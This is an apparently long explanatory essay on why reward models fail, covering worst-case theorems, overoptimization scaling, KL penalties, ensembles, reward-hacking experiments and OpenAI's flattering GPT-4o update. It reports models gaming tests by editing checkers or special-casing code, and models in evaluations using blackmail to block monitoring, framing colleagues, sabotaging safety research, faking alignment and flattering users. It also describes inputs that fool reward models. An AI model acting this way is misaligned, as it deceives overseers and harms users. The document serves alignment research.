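In practice, developers are more likely to decide in advance how much error they can accept. Fluri and colleagues prove that $D$ is unsafe in this case if some policy has a regret of at least $L$ and the actions it might take have a total probability below $\varepsilon$ in the data. A reward model can be correct everywhere except on those actions and give them very high scores. Its average error stays below $\varepsilon$, but the bad policy is optimal under it.

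The paper's first author, Lukas Fluri, illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may teach the reward model to penalize ordinary harmful answers, but very few of the harmful answers in the data will have a cat emoji in place of every space. The reward model could wrongly give answers in that style a high score with hardly any effect on its measured error.

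If there are enough such styles, no data distribution is safe. This is the case whenever at least $1/\varepsilon$ policies each have a regret of $L$ or more and no two of them ever take the same action in the same situation. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 1,001 separate styles of harmful answer, at least one style must have a probability below 0.001, because the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Collecting more examples of that style would leave another one too rare.

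There is also an exact test for safety, at least when the policy maximizes the score. For any task and regret limit, there is a matrix $M$ such that $D$ is safe exactly when every entry of $M \cdot D$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ times the range of $R$. In the three-answer example with $L = 1$, one of these conditions is that $D$ must give the harmful answer a probability above $\varepsilon$. But calculating $M$ requires knowing the true reward, which would make a reward model largely unnecessary.

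All these results concern the worst case, so one bad reward model is enough for a distribution to count as unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model. Like Friedl and colleagues' theorem about ambiguous training data, the proofs ignore inductive bias. Lukas Fluri points out that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. Experiments are needed to find out whether error-regret mismatch causes the failures seen in real chatbots.

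### Scores that rise while quality falls

In the classic experiment, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, because human judgements are expensive, and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. When they optimized against the smaller models, the gold score first rose and then fell.

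They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. This is zero if both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. For best-of-$n$ sampling it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold scores followed

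$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and optimizing beyond that makes the answers worse. The researchers chose its form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Random errors alone would not explain the fall. If a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of any rise in the score is a rise in the true reward. Optimization is less efficient in that case, but it doesn't lower the true reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to distribution shift. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond the point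 where it helps. On that explanation, the fall happens because the reward model fails to generalize.

In line with this, more comparisons delayed the fall and raised the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much difference the number of comparisons makes. In a simplified model in which true rewards follow a bell curve, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

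$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Optimizing is like picking the best of many random draws. The expected value of the best draw grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number, and the comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ answers.

Their experiments again used a gold model in place of people, this time with 70 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on $M$ accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. More data therefore make further optimization safe, but the benefit grows slowly. The experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling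 and a related way of reweighting answers, not reinforcement learning.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* explains that the true reward can rise and then fall, improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the reward model's errors relate to the answers that optimization favours.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data to train a chatbot to be helpful. The share of its answers containing lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. A summarization model began writing summaries twice as long as before. Another, trained for factual accuracy, began writing shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

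A reward model that is more accurate on ordinary answers can still make extreme errors. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text with a high score. Their main target was the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. It gave answers from the language model GPT-5 an average score of 17.5, but the gibberish averaged 33.6 in one version of the search and 43.8 in a second. In the second version, all 800 pieces of gibberish scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

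Random gibberish averaged −3.4, so a developer who tested the reward model on it would have concluded that the model handled gibberish well. Zhang and colleagues' result shows that such errors exist even in a leading reward model, and that an optimizer can find them using only the scores. It does not mean that normal training would end in gibberish, because their search had no penalty for leaving ordinary language.

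### A reward model that works for only one policy

A reward model can also seem correct because the policy trained alongside it never reached the situations it scores wrongly. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this by freezing a trained reward model and using it to train a new agent from scratch.

In one experiment, McKinney and colleagues trained a simulated running robot using a reward model learned from comparisons between short stretches of the robot's behaviour. They varied this first agent's training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the first agent performed better, but new agents trained on its reward model performed worse. The researchers suggest that the better agent produced mostly good behaviour to compare, so the reward model had little information about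 the clumsy behaviour of an agent that has just started training.

In a simpler task, agents earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The first agents rarely visited the other room, and some reward models wrongly scored parts of it higher than anywhere in the correct room. Several new agents earned almost no true reward, although the first agents had done well.

These were small tasks with simple rewards, and the researchers warn that the causes may differ in larger systems. But the experiments complicate the question of whether a reward is correct. The first agent's behaviour suggested that the reward model expressed the designers' goal well enough, yet the same frozen model then misled another agent that started from a different place.

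### Is the reward model part of the objective?

The results of the tests from earlier sections depend on whether we treat the reward model as part of the objective or as part of the system that learns the objective. The table applies the tests under both views to a case in which people judged every comparison correctly.

| Test | Reward model as part of the objective | Reward model as part of the learner |
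|---|---|---|
| Ngo's: how would the training reward score the bad answer? | The reward model scores it highly: specification failure | People would score it low: robustness failure |
| Shah's: was the feedback in training good? | The policy earned high rewards for bad answers: specification failure | People gave correct feedback on everything they saw: robustness failure |
| Hubinger's: would the best policy behave well, given unlimited data? | No, it would maximize the faulty scores: specification failure | Yes, because correct judgements would cover every answer: robustness failure |

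Ngo's causal test also gives conflicting results. In the three-answer example, correcting one of the reward model's scores would fix the policy, which suggests a specification failure. But the human judgements were already right. The reward model needed more of them, just as the CoinRun agent needed levels with the coin in other places.

Researchers also describe the problem in both ways. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs as the true objective would. By that definition, every harmful error in a reward model is a specification failure. The paper even lists goal misgeneralization among terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the falling gold score mainly to the reward model's failures outside its training distribution.

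Both descriptions are correct, because the reward model has a robustness failure and its output then becomes a faulty specification for the policy. The combined failure resembles both textbook cases. It gets worse with harder optimization, as in the boat race, and more varied training data reduce it, as in CoinRun.

The CoinRun agent did nothing to cause the distribution shift, whereas optimizing a policy against a reward model produces new inputs, and more of whichever ones the reward model overrates. The reward model therefore has to withstand a search for its mistakes, which is much harder than coping with inputs that change for unrelated reasons.

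The choice between the two descriptions also depends on a team's role. If a team receives a finished reward model and trains a policy on it, the scores are its objective, and that objective is wrong, which is a specification failure. The team that trained the reward model had human judgements as its objective, and its model failed to generalize from them, which is a robustness failure. When one company does both jobs, this division of roles no longer offers a natural way to choose between the descriptions.

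### Penalties for straying

Developers usually limit exploitation by penalizing the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, which is normally the model before reinforcement learning. The policy then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat{R}] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat{R}(y)/\lambda}$. If the reference policy in the three-answer example gives the answers with the same probabilities as the data, the results are as follows.

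| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Chance of the harmful answer | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.01% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 2.9% | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 81% | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| No penalty | 100% | 1.10 | 0.00 |

The true reward rises and then collapses, while the reward model's score never falls. The collapse is sudden because the reward model's error on each answer enters the formula for the loss of true reward as an exponential, $e^{\text{error}/\lambda}$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the general formula.

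A penalty of 0.1 works almost perfectly in the table, but only because the reward model's error is modest. If the reward model scored the harmful answer 2.5 instead of 1.1, its expected error would still be only 0.00025, but with the same penalty the policy would choose the harmful answer 99.8% of the time.

Fluri and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If the data cover every action and the reference policy is not already the best under the penalized true reward, a sufficiently accurate reward model guarantees a policy with less regret than the reference policy. But for any fixed penalty strength and tolerated error, the data are unsafe if the actions of some worst possible policy are rare enough in them. For RLHF with a KL penalty, where the reward model trains on answers from the reference policy, they also prove that the data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one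 bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Fluri expects real language models to meet this condition because they give most possible answers a tiny probability.

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original policy, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a single run under a weaker penalty with a run that replaces the reference policy with the current one at regular intervals. In theory, the two should give the same result. The reward model's scores were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements. This is a reason for caution about treating a penalty as a simple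 limit on distance, because the route that training takes also matters.

A penalty keeps the policy closer to answers that the reward model can score reliably, but it doesn't improve how the reward model generalizes or how it represents what people want. Strictly speaking, the penalty makes the objective less accurate, since nobody wants a chatbot to resemble its earlier version for its own sake. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that developers want the policy to move away from the reference when they can be confident the change is an improvement.

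Penalizing unfamiliar outcomes directly has the same drawback. Recognizing that an outcome is strange is probably easier than judging how good it is, so such a penalty could block many exploits. But some unfamiliar outcomes are good. In the case of the perfect panel, the penalty would add a flaw to an objective that had none, and a powerful agent might try to stop the world from changing.

### Ensembles

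An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they will not all overrate the same bad answer. It is meant to improve generalization, and it sometimes works well. In the two-room task of McKinney and colleagues, averaging five reward models reduced the false high scores, and every new agent then did at least as well as the agent trained alongside the ensemble.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the idea on language models. Their reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary data but disagreed about new answers, which is the underspecification described in the previous section. They disagreed most when their pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from general text, used different random seeds. With the largest reward models, best-of-$n$ sampling using a single model produced summaries that beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time. The rate was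 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining and 90% for one whose members had different pretraining.

But the chatbot trained with an ensemble of reward models was among those that put lists in about half their answers. All the reward models overrated lists, so averaging their scores made no difference. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that adding more reward models removes their independent errors but leaves the policy optimizing whatever bias they share.

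Subtracting points when the members disagree does not solve this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that disagreement does not reveal an error they all share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes the result in mathematics training with several models as evaluators. The group's score kept rising late in training while the share of correct answers fell, much as happened with a single evaluator.

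### New judgements

The most direct repair is to ask people to judge the answers that the policy has started to give, and retrain the reward model on their judgements. This fills a gap in the reward model's training data, like moving the coin in CoinRun, and also corrects the reward that the policy is trained on.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose that a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold score is

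$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

The last term, the gain from retraining, grows with the logarithm of $k$, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. This was a prediction rather than an experimental result, and it was expected to fail if the stages became too short.

A repaired reward function can work for policies other than the one that exposed its errors. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct flawed reward functions, then trained new policies on them from scratch. The new policies were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when a new policy trained for many more steps than the repair had used. The extra training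 presumably led the policy to errors that the earlier policies never found.

New judgements improve the reward model only to the extent that they are right. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, retraining will teach the reward model that preference more accurately. Gao and colleagues could not observe this problem because they defined the true reward as their gold model's scores.

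## Can a model learn reward hacking from correct feedback?

Asking people for new judgements prevents reward hacking only if incorrect rewards cause the hacking. If they do, a model that trains on correct feedback should not learn to hack, and models that train under the same reward should learn the same behaviour. Researchers have tested both predictions on language models that write code and found exceptions to each.

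The first prediction is true by definition if reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the training reward. But many researchers now also use the term for the kind of behaviour a flawed score would reward, whether or not such a score was used in training. The experiments below use this wider sense. A typical hack is code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

### Honest answers that increased hacking

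In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple programming problems and tests for its code. One test for each problem was wrong. For example, one problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. Code could pass that test only by treating those numbers as a special case, which counted as a hack.

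The researchers built their training data in three steps:

1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its code. It hacked in 28% of its answers.
2. They kept only honest answers. They sampled ten answers to each problem to find an honest one, used a language model to detect hacks, and removed two or three more that they found by hand.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the resulting 146 examples, but deleted the instruction that had encouraged it to hack.

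On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples as a control, the hack rate fell, so honest answers increased hacking only when the instruction was missing. The effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picked one of two programs and nobody had to judge which was the hack.

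The correctness of the answers still mattered, since the model hacked most when the researchers trained it on hacks and deleted the instruction. They also report that training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with it. A reader objected that this comparison is misleading, because a model trained only on hacks paired with the instruction may learn to hack only when told to.

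### What the model learned from honest answers

Each training example contained the model's reasoning as well as its code, but the researchers had filtered only for honest code. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In the smallest-number problem, the model noticed the error, considered adding a special case to get around it, and then wrote correct code. But when the researchers picked ten examples at random, they judged seven innocent, two suspicious and one borderline.

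With the instruction deleted, the model in these examples appeared to bring up the tests unprompted. Training on them could make a model think about hacking more often, while making it less likely to carry out a hack it had thought of.

Some invented numbers show how this could raise the hack rate. Suppose models never hack without first considering it, and training leads every model to consider hacking on 50% of problems and to hack on 30% of those, or 15% of all problems. If a model considered hacking on 10% of problems before training and hacked on half of those, its hack rate would rise from 5% to 15%. If it considered hacking on 90% of problems and hacked on 80% of those, its hack rate would fall from 72% to 15%.

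Training on the examples from GPT-4o-mini increased hacking in the larger GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, though, the hack rate was higher than after training with the instruction left in.

The results from these other models also suggest that subliminal learning is not the full explanation. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. This works best when the two models are closely related. Azarbal and colleagues therefore conclude that the effect was not purely subliminal, although subliminal learning may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini, where it was strongest. They have not yet trained a model on the code without the reasoning. They agreed with readers that this would be a valuable test, because the effect should mostly disappear if the reasoning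 causes it.

### Rewarding the reasoning behind an answer

Alex Turner, who suggested the experiment, had expected that correct labels might still produce bad behaviour. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that a reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, rather than giving the model a goal, and he proposed calling it a "cognition-updater". For instance, if a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the robot is probably thinking about the rubbish at that moment and not about the reward, so the reward strengthens its thoughts about rubbish.

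The simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models works in a similar way. If a model with settings $\theta$ gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and receives a reward $R$, the settings change in proportion to

$$R(x, y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th piece of the response and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The same reward multiplies every term, so a reward for the final code also makes the reasoning more likely. If honest answers earn 1 and hacks earn 0, this has the same form as fine-tuning on honest answers and discarding the rest.

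The formula also explains why the control behaved differently. When a model trains on responses it wrote to the same prompt, the average update increases the share of honest responses. Reasoning that often ends in a hack then tends to become less common, because it receives less reward than other reasoning. This need not happen when the responses come from a different prompt. Without the instruction, GPT-4o-mini would presumably have written much less about passing the tests, and training on the filtered examples taught it to write about this more.

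Correct labels should therefore usually reduce hacking on the training tasks if a model learns from its own responses to the same prompts it trains on. The exception is when the responses come from another context, which is not unusual. Developers sometimes collect a model's answers to questions with a helpful prompt added, then train it on those answers without the prompt, so that it behaves as if the prompt were always there.

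Readers disagreed about how far the result supports Turner's wider theory. One pointed out that the result concerns reasoning the model wrote down, whereas the theory also covers computations inside the network. Training favours whatever change most easily makes a response more likely, and that change may not involve the computation that first produced the response. Another reader saw nothing new in the result, since research on goal misgeneralization already assumed that a model can earn reward for the wrong reasons. But the CoinRun agent's habit of running right earned it reward in training, whereas GPT-4o-mini learned to think about special cases even though this contributed nothing to its honest answers.

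Azarbal and colleagues say their mechanism is "almost certainly not" why today's leading models hack. They worry more generally that any training that makes a model think about hacking could also make it hack, however well the reward detects hacks. They tested this only on coding problems.

Training on documents can have a similar effect without any feedback. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers changed how often a model hacked by training it on text about reward hacking. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens (words or parts of words), though the researchers note that this is a lot of text on one subject.

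Ordinary training may also reward bad reasoning even when the labels are correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) discusses models that answer hard science questions by guessing and checking instead of deriving the answer. A reward for the correct final answer is the same for both methods, and guessing earns more than giving up. The paper conjectures that this is why models learn the shortcut, but does not test the idea by training models under different rewards.

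### Neither a wrong label nor a new situation

The GPT-4o-mini experiment is difficult to classify. It doesn't look like a specification failure, because the labels were correct, or like a robustness failure, because the test problems came from the same source as the training problems. Azarbal and colleagues point out that, unlike in goal misgeneralization, the training data were not underspecified relative to the test. CoinRun's training levels never showed what to do when the coin moved, whereas the training examples here included wrong tests and always gave an honest answer.

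One reader replied that the filtering was itself a distribution shift, because the model saw only honest responses in training but had to write its own in the test. This objection has some merit. A language model writes its code after its reasoning, so the reasoning is part of the input when it writes the code, and in the test that reasoning could differ from anything in the training examples. But any language model that learns from examples faces this gap when it starts to write its own responses. If the gap is enough to classify a failure as a robustness failure, almost every failure of such a model will count as one.

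We could instead blame the labels and call the experiment a specification failure. Under the stricter version of the feedback test, good feedback rewards an answer only if the model chose it for good reasons, and the filter accepted reasoning about how to get around a test. But some of this reasoning is what a careful programmer might write after noticing a faulty test, so it isn't clear which examples a better filter should have rejected.

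### The same hacks with a different instruction

The second prediction is that the same rewards produce the same behaviour. The best-known evidence against it comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that could be hacked, for example by ending a program before any test could run. Models that learned the hacks also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, models still learned to hack but mostly did not pick up the other behaviour.

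In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the result with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and their prompts described possible hacks. Some prompts also included the statement that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They then tested the models on unrelated tasks. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system to monitor it. In another, a model that traded shares could gain more influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law.

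They combined these tests with ratings of the models' behaviour in 101 other scenarios into a single score, where a higher score means worse behaviour. The five models that learned to hack without this reassurance scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that learned to hack with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

The same program awarded the rewards in both cases, but the models' training still differed. For example, a prompt that permits hacking can make a model hack sooner, which changes the responses it learns from. The prompt also changes the task by making a hack a permitted way to complete it, whereas without that permission a hack looks more like cheating. One plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating becomes more willing to misbehave in general.

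Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) got less clear results when they repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models reliably learned to hack, but other misbehaviour spread inconsistently. They also trained one model with six versions of the prompt, and the prompts meant to inoculate the model produced the highest rates of sabotaging the monitoring system and framing a colleague. They ran each version once, with a training setting that they later found may have reduced the spread, so this is weak evidence that the prompts do harm. It does show that the prompts' benefit depends on the model or the training method.

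Golechha and colleagues' results also varied when the reward and the prompt stayed the same. They trained two copies of a small model, Olmo 7B, the same way but with different random seeds, and both learned to hack. One then framed a colleague in 65% of trials and the other in 39%. The researchers also noticed that when training penalized models more heavily for moving away from the original model, the models often hacked without mentioning it in their reasoning. They suspect this is why misbehaviour spread less in those runs, but they compared too few runs to claim it. If true, this explanation would fit Turner's view that the reasoning matters as well as the act.

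### Misbehaviour that appears only with the right cue

A model that seems unharmed by hacking may still misbehave in situations that resemble its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of normal conversations and code with hidden security flaws. When flawed code made up 20% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer formatted as Python code.

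Dubiński and colleagues found a related weakness in models trained with inoculation prompts. The models passed the ordinary tests but could misbehave when a new prompt resembled the training prompt in form, even if it meant the opposite. Training models on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. The experiments used imitation of examples rather than reinforcement learning, so Anthropic's models may be less affected.

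These results make it harder to say what the framing changed. On ordinary questions, it appears to stop the misbehaviour from spreading. But if a similar prompt brings the misbehaviour back, the framing partly limited the situations in which it appears, and tests that leave out those situations will miss it.

### What a model already associates with hacking

Jose and Stastny also tried to reassure a model before it learned to hack. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of hacking, defended this view in debate, and approved more of its own hacks. They then trained it on the coding problems without the reassuring prompt.

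The documents did not protect the model. The resulting hackers scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and all behaved worse than any of the hackers without such documents. The documents alone had made the model somewhat more willing to sabotage the monitoring system, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out. The researchers suggest that the documents strengthened an existing link between hacking and misbehaviour instead of breaking it.

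A second set of about 19,000 documents, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, had the intended effect. After reading them and going through the same training on the coding problems, the model justified its moral judgements by consequences much more often. The original model did not change in this way when it learned to hack, and neither did a model that had only read the documents. Rewards for ending programs early therefore changed the model's ethical reasoning only because it already associated hacking with judging actions by their consequences.

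Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. They tested one model on one set of coding problems. The documents contained far less text than the model's original training data, so more documents might have worked better.

### A flaw that most models never found

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can differ even in whether they learn to exploit a flawed reward. The paper introduces an environment in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, it could answer $3 \times 5 + 7$. The model can edit both the file with its answer and the file that checks the answer. The reward is 1 whenever the check passes, so the model can also earn it by changing the target or by making the check accept anything.

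The researchers trained eight models with this reward, and only two learned to exploit it. The other six got better at the arithmetic. The reward program would have rewarded all eight for cheating, but a model learns only from what it tries. A model that tampers with the files once in a million attempts, on average, has only about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 100,000 attempts. As long as a model never tampers, the flawed program gives it only correct rewards.

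Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues then trained the models that had not learned to hack to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. All of these solutions passed the check, but o4-mini had cheated in 1.2% of them, often because it could not find an answer. The following results are for one of the models trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Examples before reinforcement learning | Behaviour after reinforcement learning with the same flawed reward |
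|---|---|
| None | Did not learn to hack |
| About 15,600, of which 1.2% were hacks | Hacked on 96% of problems |
| The same examples with the hacks removed | Almost never hacked |

The 1.2% amounts to fewer than 200 examples. Without them, the flawed reward did no visible harm to this model. The examples alone caused little hacking, since the model's hack rate was close to zero when reinforcement learning began. The bad examples and the bad reward were both necessary, much like the wrong labels and the harder bugs in the bug-fixing example.

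The same examples were not enough for Llama 3.1 8B, which still almost never hacked. The examples may also have affected which hack a model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always disabled the check, while a smaller model that had learned to hack from the reward alone always changed the target to a number it could reach.

One could also call the bad examples a specification failure, because the researchers selected the solutions with the same flawed check. But the reinforcement learning reward was equally wrong in all three rows of the table, so its flaw cannot explain why only one version of the model hacked.

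### From one kind of cheating to another

Hacking can also spread to tasks where it was never rewarded. Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and showed them up to three of the tests for each problem. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were hacks rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. For a related model specialized in coding, the share rose from 4% to 41%.

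The models could not reuse their original trick on these problems and instead cheated by writing the expected answers into their code. This suggests that they had learned something broader than how to disable one check. A language model classified solutions as cheating or not, and its labels agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human judges, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

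Beigi, Jin and colleagues found a similar effect between more distant tasks in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026). They trained a language model to exploit a reward model for code, then measured its sycophancy as how often it gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed. The rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the model had received no reward for sycophancy. Training for sycophancy also raised the rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

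Beigi and colleagues rewarded this model for avoiding a detector as well as for earning a high score, so its training was more adversarial than usual. They also compared it with a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so part of the increase could come from reinforcement learning on code in general rather than from hacking.

Checking training data one answer at a time would not prevent all reward hacking, since GPT-4o-mini learned it from answers that were all honest.

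### How far labels and generalization can vary separately

Whether labels are correct does not determine what a model learns from them. In the two experiments with prompts, researchers changed how a model generalized while keeping the labels the same. Azarbal and colleagues removed an instruction from the prompt, and training on honest answers then led to more hacking. Rewarding hacking did less harm after Anthropic's researchers added an instruction.

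But an instruction is also part of what designers specify. If designers tell a model that it may pass the tests by any means, a reward for hacking the tests becomes consistent with the instruction. We could therefore describe inoculation prompting as leaving a specification failure in place and improving generalization, or as repairing the specification by changing the instruction to match the reward. The intended goal doesn't settle which description is right, because the designers accept the hacks only during training and still want working code in the end.

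It is also hard to change the labels without affecting generalization. When Azarbal and colleagues filtered out hacks, they also chose which reasoning the model would imitate. In *Countdown-Code*, the reward errors a model encountered depended on what it already tended to try, so two models trained with the same reward program can receive feedback of very different quality.

The distinction works better for a single behaviour than for a whole model. Jose and Stastny's model earned rewards for ending programs before the tests ran, so that behaviour was a specification failure. It never earned a reward for blackmail or framing a colleague, so those were robustness failures. The specification failure helped cause the others, since models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes did not become more misaligned.

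Even this approach does not classify the hacks that GPT-4o-mini learned from honest answers, because nobody rewarded them and they appeared on the same kind of problem the model was trained on.

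## How do recent real failures divide between the two kinds?

In the reward-hacking experiments, researchers chose the training data and the rewards, so they knew which labels were wrong. When a commercial system fails, investigators must reconstruct what happened from records that the developer controls. Three recent failures have unusually detailed public accounts: an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, a set of security tests in which Anthropic's models attacked real computers, and a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

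### Four layers of specification

CoinRun's designers expressed their goal through a reward program and a set of levels. The developers of a large language model express theirs in at least four layers:

- the training reward, which usually combines several scores;
- a written behaviour policy, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave;
- the task prompt, which contains the instructions for a particular job;
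- the environment set-up, which includes the computers, tools and permissions the model can use and the program that scores its work.

The reward changes the model itself. A written policy affects the model only if developers turn it into rewards, training examples or instructions. A prompt works only as far as the model follows it. The set-up limits what the model can do, regardless of the reward, policy or prompt.

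Developers can get one layer right and another wrong. We therefore can't say whether "the objective" was correct without saying which layer we mean.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

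During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response with several reward signals, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to its training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

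An invented example shows how two harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose that the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the total rewards are

$$R_{\text{frank}} = 0.8 - 0.3w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once $w$ exceeds one third. If $w$ starts at 0 and two changes each add 0.2, either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, 0.74 to 0.66, so testing them separately would reveal no problem. Together they raise $w$ to 0.4 and put the flattering answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.68.

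OpenAI's tests before release also found little wrong. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward, so the trial was poorly suited to showing that users were rewarding the wrong thing. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

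By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

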